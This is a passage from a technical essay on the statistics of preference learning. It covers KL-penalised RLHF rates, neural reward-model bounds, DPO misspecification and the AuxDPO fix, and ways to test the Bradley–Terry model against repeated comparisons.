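In all of these theorems, the loss is relative to the best penalised policy, which may have a much lower expected reward than a policy that always picks the best response. If the reference policy gives equal probability to two responses with rewards 0 and 1, the best penalised policy at β = 1 picks the better one 73% of the time. Its penalised loss is zero, but its expected reward is 0.27 lower than if it always picked the better response.

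A smaller β reduces this difference, but more comparisons are needed before the fast rate applies. If the reference policy is uniform over 1,000 responses, the penalised optimum can fall short of the best response by up to β · log 1,000, or 6.9β. Guaranteeing a shortfall below 0.01 requires a β of about 0.0014, which is smaller than the target accuracy, so the number of comparisons again grows like 1/ε². Liu makes the general point that a penalty used only to approximate the unpenalised problem does not improve the rate.

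A strong penalty has the opposite problem, because the reference policy may already be good enough without any comparison data. With rewards between 0 and 1, its penalised loss is at most 1/(8β), which is 0.025 at β = 5. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) warns that strengthening the penalty to improve a bound can make the learning problem trivial in this way.

The true reward can improve much more slowly than the penalised loss. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, replace the penalty with a limit K on the KL divergence and ask how much true reward M comparisons can add. In their model, the rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt. Whatever the method, the gain is at most

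σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

If K is not the limiting factor, going from 10,000 to 100,000 relevant comparisons raises this bound by only about 11%. The 1/n results are consistent with this because they fix β and measure how quickly the fitted policy approaches a fixed target. Aouad and colleagues let the policy move further from the reference as data accumulate, and the best of many normal draws is only slightly better than the best of a few.

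They tested the formula by having a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs and training smaller reward models on the labels. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The labels came from a model, so the test doesn't cover how human judgements depart from a single reward.

The penalty also leaves the earlier assumptions in place. Large rewards still flatten the likelihood, which produces the factor e^B, and the data still have to cover the relevant policies. If the preference model is wrong, the error may not shrink at all with more data. Suppose raters' liking for long answers leaves an error in the learned reward with a standard deviation of 0.05 among responses to the same prompt. At β = 0.1, the policy then falls short of the optimum by about 0.0125 however many comparisons the developer collects, and halving β doubles the shortfall.

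### What a developer can check

The developer chooses β, whereas no finite sample can confirm the margin parameter α. The developer can also estimate the trained model's KL divergence from the reference policy by sampling responses from the trained model and averaging the log-ratio of the probabilities that the two models assign to them.

The same samples show whether training reached the policy in the theorems. For that policy, the fitted reward minus β times the log-ratio is the same for every response to a prompt. If this quantity varies by an amount small compared with β, its variance divided by 2β approximates how far training fell short on the fitted objective. Reinforcement learning on a large model may not reach that policy exactly, and none of the bounds above includes this shortfall.

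The error in the rewards is harder to measure. One way is to train two reward models on separate halves of the data and compare their scores on the policy's responses, after subtracting each model's average for the prompt. If the scores differ with a standard deviation of 0.07 and the two errors are independent, each model's error is about 0.05. That is half of β when β = 0.1, so the quadratic formula is a reasonable guide, but it would not be at β = 0.01, where the error is five times β. The comparison misses errors that the two models share, including those from biased raters or a reward class that is too small.

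The effect of β depends on the scale of the fitted rewards, which filtering and best-of-N sampling can change. A developer who reports β should therefore also report the typical spread of fitted rewards among responses to the same prompt.

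## The class of reward functions: linear models, neural networks and policies

The fast rates under a KL penalty depend on the reward error shrinking as comparisons accumulate. The error shrinks to zero only if the reward class contains the true reward, or gets arbitrarily close to it as the class grows with the data.

### What realizability buys

Write L(r) for the expected log-likelihood of a reward function r, and L̂(r) for its average over the n comparisons. Maximum likelihood picks r̂, the member of the class with the highest L̂. Let r̃ be the member with the highest L, and r* the true reward. Luo and colleagues split the likelihood shortfall into four differences:

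L(r*) − L(r̂) = [L(r*) − L(r̃)] + [L(r̃) − L̂(r̃)] + [L̂(r̃) − L̂(r̂)] + [L̂(r̂) − L(r̂)].

The difference L̂(r̃) − L̂(r̂) is never positive, because r̂ has the highest L̂. The two differences between L and L̂ are sampling errors, and each is at most the largest such difference in the class. The remaining term, L(r*) − L(r̃), is the approximation error, which does not depend on n and is zero under realizability.

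Under realizability, the true reward maximises L whichever pairs the raters compare, so the choice of pairs affects only how precise the estimate is. If the class does not contain the true reward, r̃ can change with the share of comparisons that each pair receives.

A linear reward on frozen features can leave regret that more data doesn't remove. The developer passes each response through a language model to get fixed features, then fits one weight per feature. Suppose length is the only feature and every comparison pairs a long answer with a short one. On technical questions, which make up 80% of prompts, the long answer is better by 1. On casual questions, the short answer is better by 1. Raters then prefer the long answer 73% of the time on technical questions, 27% on casual ones and 64% overall. Maximum likelihood gives the long answer an advantage of 0.57 on every prompt. A policy that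 maximizes this reward always picks the long answer, which is worse by 1 on a fifth of prompts, so regret is 0.2 even with unlimited data. The average log loss is 0.654 per comparison, compared with 0.582 for the true reward.

Adding a second weight that applies to length only on technical questions removes the whole error. But under Lemma 3.1 the number of comparisons needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of features, so a developer can't add every product of features just in case.

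The developer also cannot estimate a separate score for every response. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that N responses typically come with only N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log N. The paper contrasts this with a public leaderboard that ranks 130 language models from 1.7 million comparisons. A reward model therefore has to share information between responses through their features, so Sun and colleagues assume that the true reward is some function of a known, fixed embedding. If two responses have the same embedding but raters value them differently, no function of that embedding can fit both values.

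### The neural-network bound

Luo and colleagues assume that the true reward is a smooth function of d input coordinates. In this part β measures smoothness and has nothing to do with the KL penalty. At β = 1 the reward can't change faster than a fixed rate, and at β = 2 its slope can't either. For a network of width W and depth D, they bound two errors:

- The stochastic error is of order WD/√n, up to logarithms. The proof covers the class with finitely many networks, and the logarithm of their number grows like D times the number of parameters, or about W²D².
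- The approximation error is of order (M₁M₂)^(−2β/d), where width and depth grow roughly in proportion to M₁ and M₂.

The number of parameters grows with the square of the width but only linearly with depth, so the paper fixes the width and lets the depth grow, with M₂ = n^(d/(2d+4β)). Both errors are then of order n^(−β/(d+2β)). Dividing by the curvature constant and the spectral gap gives a bound on the squared reward error (Theorem 3.8), and applying the margin exponent turns that into a bound on regret (Theorem 3.9).

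The classical rate for the squared error of a function with smoothness β is n^(−2β/(d+2β)), which has twice the exponent of the rate in Theorem 3.8. At β = 2, d = 10 and one million comparisons, the classical factor is about 0.02 and the theorem's is about 0.14. The slower rate comes from the proof and doesn't show that comparisons are harder to learn from. The expected log-likelihood is flat at its maximum, so a small reward error lowers it only in proportion to the error squared, but the approximation bound uses a drop proportional to the error itself. The stochastic bound uses the largest deviation over the whole class, although networks close to the true reward deviate much less. Tightening both steps would square both terms, so the same depth would still balance them and the exponent would double.

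Other work already has parts of this improvement. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the doubled exponent in its approximation term for β up to 1, but its sampling term still includes a part of order 1/√n. Sun and colleagues bound a truncated form of the KL divergence between true and fitted win probabilities. Their exponent depends on a further regularity parameter and equals the classical one when that parameter is 1.

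The constants are a bigger problem than the exponent. For β = 2, d = 10 and one million comparisons, the formulas in Theorem 3.9 give a network about one million units wide and 290,000 layers deep, with about 3 × 10^17 parameters. The bound on the squared error in Theorem 3.8 contains the factor (⌊β⌋ + 1)⁴ · d^(⌊β⌋+1) · (log n)², where ⌊β⌋ is β rounded down. This factor is about 15 million here, so even with every other constant set to 1, the bound is about 2 million and would fall below 1 only after roughly 10^65 comparisons. The theorem describes how the error eventually behaves, but a developer can't use it to decide how large a network to train.

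### The width-and-depth experiment

The first experiment in Luo and colleagues tests the trade-off itself. It uses the same simulated problem as the label-ambiguity experiment. They trained networks with widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13 on 16,384 comparisons, and repeated each configuration 50 times. (They give the largest parameter count as about 20 million, but by their own formula a network at the top of both ranges has about 200 million.)

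Regret fell as networks became wider and deeper, then rose once they became too large. The pattern was the same under the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models and with two other reward functions. Many different architectures came close to the lowest regret, which helps developers because they must choose an architecture without knowing how smooth human preferences are.

This result is consistent with two opposing errors, but it doesn't test the prescribed network sizes. With 16,384 comparisons and ten coordinates, the formula gives more than 10,000 layers whatever the smoothness. Every network in the experiment was far smaller, and the larger of these already performed worse.

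### What the rates mean for language models

Ten coordinates are very few. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model represents each token by 4,096 numbers, and a reward model built on it takes a vector of that length as input. The table shows both factors for β = 2 and one million comparisons.

| Input dimension d | Factor in Theorem 3.8 | Classical factor | Increase in data that halves the classical factor |
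|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.019 | 11 times |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 67 million times |
| 4,096 | 0.993 | 0.987 | more than 10^308 times |

At d = 4,096, neither rate guarantees a noticeable improvement from any amount of data people could collect. But reward models do improve with more comparisons, so something other than smoothness in all 4,096 directions must make them learnable.

A common explanation is low intrinsic dimension. If the embeddings of real responses lie close to a ten-dimensional curved surface, a network only has to learn how reward varies along that surface, and such results replace d in the exponent with the surface's dimension. Luo and colleagues cite this work, but their theorem uses the full d. The explanation also requires the reward to be smooth along the surface, which is doubtful for pairs like the two solutions that differ in a single digit. If β is 0.5 instead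 of 2, halving the classical factor takes 2,048 times the data even at dimension ten. Pretraining may help by moving right and wrong answers further apart, but a rate for a fixed embedding assumes this has already happened.

### Direct preference optimization as a restricted class

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also estimates a reward, by inverting the formula for the policy that maximises KL-penalised reward. The implicit reward of a policy π is β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. DPO chooses the policy whose implicit reward makes the comparisons most probable. If the policy class contained every possible distribution over responses, the implicit rewards would include every reward function, up to a constant for each prompt. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so its implicit rewards form a surface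 of much lower dimension than the space of all reward functions.

Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what happens when the true reward lies off this surface. They assume that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and that data are unlimited. DPO then picks the implicit reward r that minimises

sum over pairs of (number of comparisons) · KL(true win probability ‖ win probability under r).

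The fitted reward is a projection of the true reward onto the set of reward functions that the model class can represent, weighted by how many times each pair of responses was compared. Two datasets from the same raters can therefore lead to different policies if their comparison counts differ.

Their example has one prompt and three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The reference policy is uniform. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Its implicit rewards are therefore α, −α and 0, plus a constant, where α = βθ. The true rewards rank both A and B above C, but no value of α does.

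If nearly all comparisons are between A and C, DPO matches the win probability of 0.73 for that pair by setting α close to 1. This lowers the probability of B, the best response. At β = 1, the policy gives A a probability of 0.67 and B only 0.09, and expected reward falls from 1 under the reference policy to 0.85. Gopalan and colleagues state the result for a large imbalance in the counts, but a moderate one is enough. If the other two pairs have equal shares, α has the wrong sign once more than about 65% of the comparisons are between A and C.

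Two-stage RLHF avoids this failure if its reward model is accurate. With the true reward and the same one-parameter policy at β = 1, the best θ is about −1, which gives B a probability of 0.66. The comparison counts don't affect this result, because the reward model can represent all three rewards and the policy is optimised on its own responses. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the related point that when a policy class leaves out the best policy, the fitted policy is the one in the class that best predicts preferences, which need not be the one closest to the best policy.

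### The proposed correction

AuxDPO, the correction by Gopalan and colleagues, adds a free number δ(x, y) to the implicit reward of each response. Without a constraint, these numbers could fit all the preferences by themselves and leave the policy unchanged. When the KL penalty is strong, the best policy that two-stage RLHF can reach in the policy class depends on the reward only through one average per policy parameter. This is the average, under the reference policy, of the reward times the derivative of the log-probability with respect to that parameter. AuxDPO requires these averages to be zero for δ. Adding δ then makes the reward class large enough to contain the true reward without changing which policy that reward leads to.

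In the three-response example, the constraint requires A and B to have the same δ. The true rewards (1, 2, 0) then split into an implicit reward of (−0.5, 0.5, 0) and a δ of (1.5, 1.5, 0). AuxDPO finds α = −0.5 regardless of the comparison counts, as long as the comparisons connect all three responses. This value is correct when the penalty is strong. At β = 1 it gives θ = −0.5, while the best value is about −1, so the policy moves in the right direction but not far enough.

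The practical version of AuxDPO is harder to justify. It has one δ for each of the 2n responses in the dataset and replaces the constraint with a penalty term. A language model usually has far more parameters than the dataset has responses, so one would expect the derivatives for the different responses to be linearly independent. If they are, only δ = 0 meets the constraint exactly on the dataset, and AuxDPO becomes ordinary DPO. Any benefit must then come from enforcing the constraint loosely, which the theory doesn't cover.

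The experiments still favour AuxDPO. Gopalan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across academic subjects. IPO and DPOP are two earlier variants of DPO.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro questions |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
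| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

Training with DPO on UltraFeedback reduced accuracy in several subjects, including biology, history and law, while AuxDPO raised it in all three. Results on two smaller models and a second benchmark were mostly similar, although IPO did better than AuxDPO in one case. These comparisons don't include two-stage RLHF, so they don't show that AuxDPO gets closer to the policy it is meant to approximate. The gains could also come from the extra variables acting as regularisation.

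### When RLHF or DPO has the advantage

The three-response example has an adequate reward class and an inadequate policy class. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares RLHF and DPO for every combination of adequate and inadequate reward and policy classes, again with unlimited data. It measures performance by the penalised objective under the true reward.

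| Reward class contains the true reward | Policy class contains the best policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Both methods find the best policy |
| Yes | No | RLHF finds the best policy in the class; DPO may do worse |
| No | Yes | DPO finds the best policy; RLHF may do worse |
| No | No | Equal if the reward class matches the implicit rewards; otherwise either may win |

DPO can still do poorly when only the policy class is too small, even if it collects new comparisons during training (online DPO). When the reward and policy classes are both too small and match each other, online DPO can outperform two-stage RLHF, because the new comparisons concentrate on responses that the current policy produces.

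Shi and colleagues argue that the policy often has a harder function to represent than the reward model. The reward class may therefore not be the first to fail, even though the reward model is seldom larger than the policy in practice. A policy generates one token at a time, so the probability of the first token must reflect the rewards of everything that might follow. In their two-token example, the reward of the first token depends on only k of d features, but the corresponding part of the best policy can depend on all d.

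This also affects how much data each method needs, even when both classes are adequate. The squared error of the policy's implicit reward is at least of order d/n, while a computationally efficient estimator of the reward achieves √(k · log(d)/n), up to logarithmic factors. With d = 1,000, k = 5 and 2,000 comparisons, these rates are 0.5 and 0.13. Because d/n shrinks faster, the guaranteed advantage disappears after about 29,000 comparisons. An estimator that searches over all small sets of features achieves k · log(d)/n and keeps its advantage, but the search usually takes too much computation.

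Shi and colleagues ran experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, using an existing reward model as the ground truth. They weakened the policy by freezing half of its layers, or the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. When only one of the two was weak, the results matched the theory. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model was more accurate than DPO's implicit reward, and its advantage was clearest with few samples. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) also cites evidence from 2024 that implicit rewards generalise worse when the data distribution changes.

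### Checking the reward class

A developer can check the class by training on more and more comparisons and watching the loss on held-out pairs. If the loss stops falling, the level it reaches doesn't show whether the class is too small or the labels are noisy. In the length example, the model with one weight levels off at 0.654 because its class is too small. If raters instead preferred the long answer 64% of the time on every prompt, technical or casual, the same model would be exactly right, and its loss would still level off at 0.654 because of label noise alone.

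Preferences that no scalar reward can reproduce are another possible cause. Wills and colleagues bound the excess loss by an approximation term, an estimation term and a term for such preferences. A larger network reduces only the approximation term, and more comparisons reduce only the estimation term. If the loss stops falling with both larger networks and more comparisons, the cause is therefore still ambiguous.

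Repeated labels can measure the noise directly. Let p be the true win probability for a pair and q the model's prediction. If the label is 1 when the first response wins and 0 otherwise, the expected squared difference between the label and q is

p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

Two raters agree with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p), so if their average agreement rate is A, label noise contributes (1 − A)/2 to the held-out squared error. The rest is the model's error in win probabilities. In both versions of the length example, the held-out squared error is 0.231. When the class is too small, raters agree on 61% of pairs, so noise accounts for 0.197 and the model for 0.034. When the labels are noisy instead, raters agree on 54% of pairs and noise accounts for all of the error. About a thousand held-out pairs with two judgements each would be enough to tell the two versions apart.

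The developer can look for the source of the model's own error by varying model size and the amount of data together. Aouad and colleagues used a suitable design for a different purpose, training models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They added prompts in a fixed order and kept 300 comparisons per prompt. If more data help at every model size, estimation error is still large. If larger models help mainly when data are plentiful, the smaller class was too restrictive. If neither helps and repeated labels still show an error, the models may all fail to capture the same part of the preferences, or there may be no scalar reward that fits them.

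A reward model can be calibrated and still be wrong on a whole class of questions. Calibration means that, for example, responses with a predicted win probability of 0.64 win 64% of the time. The one-weight model is perfectly calibrated but wrong on every casual question. Some uses don't require calibration. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. That is enough for a policy that picks the top-scoring response, but not for one with a KL penalty.

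Residuals by topic and length are better at exposing a class that is too small. For each held-out pair, the developer records whether the longer response won, subtracts the predicted probability that it would, and averages the result within each topic. In the length example, the averages are +0.09 for technical questions and −0.37 for casual ones, and a few dozen casual pairs would reveal the problem. The residual is computed for the longer response because, if it were computed for the first response in each pair and the order were random, positive and negative residuals would cancel in every topic.

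Averaging over all topics would miss the error too. Unconstrained maximum likelihood with a linear reward makes the residuals uncorrelated with every feature in the model on the training data, so a check on length alone finds nothing once length is a feature. The informative checks use combinations of features, or properties of the responses that the model leaves out. With a hundred groups, about five will have an average residual at least two standard errors from zero by chance, so the developer should confirm a suspicious group on fresh comparisons before adding a feature for it.

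## Testing and replacing the Bradley–Terry assumption

A larger reward class helps only if some reward function can reproduce the raters' win probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that such a function exists. A developer can test this assumption before fitting any reward model by collecting repeated labels on a few well-chosen pairs.

### The log-odds test

Take three responses A, B and C to the same prompt. Log-odds add under the Bradley–Terry model, so the quantity

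D = log-odds(A over B) + log-odds(B over C) − log-odds(A over C)

must be zero.

Suppose A beats B with probability 0.7 and B beats C with probability 0.7. Each preference has log-odds of 0.85. The Bradley–Terry model adds these, so it predicts log-odds of 1.69 for A over C, or a probability of 0.845. If raters prefer A to C only 70% of the time, D is 0.85.

Whether we could detect this in a sample depends on the standard error of D. With m labels per pair, an estimated log-odds has a variance of about 1/(m·p(1 − p)), which is 4.8/m at p = 0.7. D combines three independent estimates, so its variance is about 14.3/m. The expected z-score is about 1.6 with 50 labels per pair, below the usual cutoff of 1.96, and about 3.2 with 200.

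The number of labels needed depends heavily on the kind of violation:

| True win probabilities (A over B, B over C, A over C) | D | Labels per pair for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.70, 0.30 (a cycle) | 2.54 | about 17 |
| 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.85 | about 160 |
| 0.84, 0.84, 0.98 (Thurstone's model with gaps of 1, 1 and 2) | −0.42 | about 2,600 |

Cycles are easy to detect. In the second row, the order A, B, C is consistent and only the strengths of the preferences are wrong, so detecting the error takes about nine times as many labels as detecting a cycle. A slightly wrong link function is even harder to detect, partly because log-odds are hard to estimate for one-sided pairs.

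These figures assume independent labels. If the same people judge all three pairs, their answers may be correlated, and the developer should compute the standard error by resampling raters instead of individual labels.

A test on one prompt also gives little evidence about other prompts. We can instead collect a few labels on triples from many prompts and add up the squared z-scores. If every prompt had the violation in the second row, 10 labels per pair on about 65 prompts would be enough to detect it. That is four times as many labels as for a single triple, but it tests the assumption across many prompts. With only 10 labels per pair, the normal approximation is poor, so the cutoff should come from simulation.

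### Data that cannot refute the model

In many preference datasets, each prompt has two responses, and each response appears in only one pair. If the reward function is unrestricted, such data can't contradict the Bradley–Terry model, however many labels each pair has. If one response beats the other with probability p, a reward gap of log(p/(1 − p)) reproduces p exactly, and no other pair constrains that gap.

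The model makes a testable prediction only where the compared pairs form a closed loop. The number of independent predictions is

(compared pairs) − (responses) + (connected groups of responses).

Comparing all six pairs of four responses gives 6 − 4 + 1 = 3 predictions. A ring of four responses gives one, and a chain or a star gives none. Best-of-N sampling pushes the comparisons towards a star around the best response, so it also removes the evidence against the Bradley–Terry model.

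One label on each pair of responses in a triple is barely enough to test the Bradley–Terry model, because the labels can form a cycle by chance, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, or the reverse. Under the model, the two directions are equally likely and each has a probability of at most 1/8, so a cycle rate above 25% over many triples would refute it. A lower rate would not confirm it. If A beats B, B beats C and A beats C each with probability 0.7, the model is violated but the cycle rate is only 21%, which is lower than the 25% for three equally good responses that satisfy the model.

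If the reward is restricted to a weighted sum of known features, Bradley–Terry implies that the log-odds are linear in the feature differences, and one comparison on each of many prompts can contradict that. However, either a missing feature or a wrong link can cause a rejection, whereas a closed loop of comparisons tests the choice model alone.

### A minimax test for many responses

With many responses there are many loops, and testing them one by one is wasteful. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, combine them into one statistic. (Bradley–Terry–Luce is another name for the same model.)

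They start from a random walk over n responses. The walker stands on one response, picks another at random, and moves there if the other one wins a comparison. In the long run the walker spends a share π_i of the time on response i. The Bradley–Terry model holds exactly when every pair satisfies

(π_i + π_j) · P(j beats i) = π_j,

which means that the walker moves from i to j as often as from j to i.

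In the example with three win probabilities of 0.7, the walker spends 54% of the time on A, 29% on B and 18% on C. The two sides of the equation differ by 0.038 for every pair, because the walker goes from C to B to A and back to C more often than in reverse.

The separation measure is the square root of the summed squared mismatches, divided by n times the largest π_i. Makur and Singh prove that, up to constant factors, this measure matches the root-mean-square difference between the true win probabilities and those of the nearest Bradley–Terry model. In the example, the measure is 0.058, and the nearest Bradley–Terry model has win probabilities of about 0.65, 0.65 and 0.77, which are typically off by 0.06.

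The test statistic T estimates the sum of squared mismatches from the labels, and this estimate must be constructed so that noise doesn't look like a violation. Squaring an observed win rate overestimates p² on average, because noise adds to the average of the square. If a response wins Z of k comparisons, Makur and Singh instead use Z(Z − 1)/(k(k − 1)), whose average is exactly p². This formula requires k to be at least 2, so pairs with a single label contribute nothing to T.

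#### How small a violation the test can find

A test of the Bradley–Terry model can reject it when it is true or accept it when it is false. Makur and Singh define the critical threshold as the smallest separation from the model at which some test keeps the sum of the two worst-case error probabilities at or below 1/2. If raters compare every pair of n responses k times, the threshold is of order 1/√(nk). The upper bound also holds when some pairs are left out, as long as the comparison graph is well connected, responses appear in similar numbers of pairs, and win probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

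The sampling error of the fitted win probabilities is also of order 1/√(nk) when the model is true, so a violation becomes detectable roughly when it exceeds that error.

With all constants set to 1, detecting a typical violation of 0.05 requires nk = 400. Makur and Singh count each pair in both orders, so this takes 7,600 labels with n = 20 responses and k = 20, or 79,600 labels with n = 200 and k = 2. A small set of responses with many repeats needs fewer labels, but the result applies only to that set. The theorem also concerns one large set of items, while a typical prompt has only a few responses. Adding up small tests over many prompts suits such data better, although the theorem doesn't cover it.

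#### Choosing the cutoff, and what the experiments found

The constants in the theorem are too loose to give a usable cutoff, so Makur and Singh propose two ways to get one from data. The first simulates many Bradley–Terry models with the same numbers of comparisons and takes the 95th percentile of T. The second shuffles the real data by repeatedly finding a cycle among the recorded outcomes, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, and reversing it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a cycle and its reverse are equally likely, so the shuffled data show how T varies when the model is true. In simulations on Bradley–Terry data, the two cutoffs agreed closely.

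In real data from one-day cricket matches between eight national teams from 1999 to 2017, T exceeded the cutoff for most of the time spans tested. Makur and Singh attribute this partly to home advantage, which the test can detect because it treats "i at home to j" and "j at home to i" as different comparisons. For fifteen American football teams from 2001 to 2016, the model fitted much better over short spans than over long ones, probably because the teams' strengths changed.

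Neither result is evidence about human judgements of text, but similar causes could plausibly affect those judgements. Raters may favour whichever response they see first, and their standards may drift over a long labelling project. A developer who records the display order and date of each label can check for both effects before concluding that no reward fits the data. Pooling raters with different tastes could also cause a poor fit.

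A violation too small to detect can still affect a ranking. Makur and Singh construct models whose distance from the Bradley–Terry class shrinks like 1/√n, the same order as the critical threshold for fixed k. In these models, average win rate and π rank two responses in opposite orders. The harm is slight, though, because the two responses' average win rates differ by only 0.01/n.

### How often judgements are intransitive

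Most of the recent measurements are of language model judges, which many developers now use in place of some human raters. These measurements count preference cycles (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A) but do not test whether log-odds add, as Bradley–Terry requires.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports an intransitivity rate of 0.020 for GPT-4o's labels on Nectar, a public preference dataset. GPT-4o was less intransitive than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. When the judges reasoned in writing before comparing two responses, they became more accurate but also more intransitive, so lower intransitivity does not always mean better judgements. *ELSPR* (2025) describes intransitivity as significant even for GPT-4 and notes that earlier attempts to reduce it with six prompt templates had limited success.

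The measured rate of cycles depends on the procedure. If a judge scores each response separately and the average scores are then compared, no cycle can appear, whatever the judge's underlying preferences. In pairwise comparisons, a judge that favours the first response shown can produce cycles even when its preferences have none. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) therefore varies the order of the responses when it counts cycles in the judgments of Llama 3 models.

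Counting violations also treats mild and severe ones alike. If a judge always prefers A to B and B to C, the count is the same whether the judge prefers A to C 49% of the time or never. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) therefore adds a second measure, which records how far each triple departs from transitivity.

Even a cycle rate of zero would not establish the Bradley–Terry model, since the example with three win probabilities of 0.7 has no cycle but still violates the model. Nor can a rate for GPT-4o show how common intransitive preferences are among the people who label a given dataset. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* cites earlier evidence that human preferences can be intransitive, but measuring how often this happens in a dataset would take repeated human labels on closed loops.

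### Weaker assumptions and what they leave identified

If the Bradley–Terry model fails, one can still keep some of its assumptions. The table lists the options from mildest to most drastic and shows how often A can beat C under each, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time.

| Assumption | Allowed win probability of A over C | What comparisons can identify | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
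| Logistic link | 0.845 | Reward gaps | The link may be wrong |
| Thurstone's link | 0.853 | Reward gaps | The link may be wrong |
| Unknown increasing link | Anything above 0.7 | Reward gaps up to a common scale, with rich enough data | Estimating the link as well as the reward |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | 0.7 or more | Win probabilities and an order | No reward gaps; the best estimator is hard to compute |
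| No restriction | Anything | Win probabilities | A model of pairs, and a game to solve |

To switch to another known link, the developer only has to replace the logistic function in the likelihood and fit the reward as before. The switch makes little difference when preferences are moderate. The logistic and Thurstone predictions in the table differ by 0.008, and telling them apart on one triple would take about 35,000 labels per pair. The choice matters more for lopsided pairs, where the same win probability implies quite different rewards under the two links. Neither link can fit a true win probability of 0.7 for A over C.

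### An unknown link

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* keeps the assumption that win probabilities depend on a reward difference, but lets the data determine the link. Like DPO, it works with a policy's implicit reward, β·log(π/π_ref). For a candidate policy π, write h(x, y) = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). If the policy class contains the best policy, then for that policy

P(y preferred to y′ given x) = Ψ(h(x, y) − h(x, y′)),

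where Ψ is an unknown non-decreasing function. Econometricians call this a single-index model, because the prompt and both responses affect the outcome only through one number, the difference in h.

#### Why the scale is lost

Ψ absorbs β, so comparisons can't determine the scale of the rewards. Since the effect of a fixed KL penalty depends on that scale, *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* instead fixes a budget for the KL divergence from the reference policy and lets the penalty adjust. Doubling all rewards then doubles the penalty and leaves the policy unchanged, but the developer can no longer choose β directly.

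Losing more than the reward's scale would be a problem. If the link is unknown and two separate pairs have win probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9, we can tell only that the second reward gap is larger, not whether it is twice or ten times as large. Comparisons among three responses solve this, because the gaps must add up, both in the true reward and in any candidate that fits the data. If an increasing function m converts the candidate's gaps into the true ones, it must satisfy m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v), and the only increasing functions that do so multiply by a constant. The data distribution must therefore allow all three comparisons in a triple, over a wide enough range of gaps.

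An unknown link also makes the model harder to refute. On one triple, an increasing link requires only that A beat C more often than A beats B and more often than B beats C. It also constrains how two triples compare. If A beats B at least as often as A′ beats B′, and B beats C at least as often as B′ beats C′, then A must beat C at least as often as A′ beats C′. A developer can check this on triples from different prompts, because the link is the same for all prompts.

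#### Fitting the policy without the link

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* gives three methods. The simplest, PSPO, works as follows:

1. For a candidate policy, compute the difference in h for every comparison.
2. Find the non-decreasing curve that best predicts the labels from these differences.
3. Score the policy by the likelihood under that curve, and choose the policy with the highest score.

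DPO follows the same procedure with the logistic curve fixed in advance. PSPO converges to the best policy as data accumulate, but the theorem gives no rate, and the objective can be rough and hard to optimise. A second method, OSPO, replaces the monotone curve with a smooth regression. Its objective is designed so that, near the best policy, errors in the curve affect the result only through their squares. A third method, RSPO, does not estimate the curve. It looks for a policy that gives larger differences in h to comparisons the first response won than to those it lost. Both OSPO and RSPO have convergence rates, which depend on the complexity of the policy class.

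The guarantees need the familiar assumptions that the policy class contains the best policy, the differences in h are bounded, and the comparisons cover pairs drawn from the reference policy. The theorem that turns errors in h into errors in the policy also assumes that every possible response has a probability of at least some ε > 0 under the reference policy. For long texts ε is tiny, so the theorem's constant may be very large.

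*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* presents its experiments as a proof of concept for robustness to a wrong link. They use synthetic data and Qwen3 language models trained on UltraFeedback. They don't show how far the link of real human raters is from the logistic one, which determines how much a developer would gain.

### An order without reward gaps

*Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) drops the assumption that win probabilities depend on a difference in rewards and requires only a form of stochastic transitivity. In the strong form, if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models satisfy this condition, and so does the example with three win probabilities of 0.7. The example from the first section,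 with win probabilities of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.60, violates it even though its order is consistent.

Dropping the Bradley–Terry assumption could make estimates much less accurate, because a Bradley–Terry model of n responses has only n − 1 free rewards, while a table of win probabilities has n(n − 1)/2 entries. With 100 responses and 10 labels on every pair, estimating each entry separately gives a typical error of 0.16 for nearly even pairs. A correct Bradley–Terry model reduces that to about 0.02, because it uses 99 pairs to estimate each reward.

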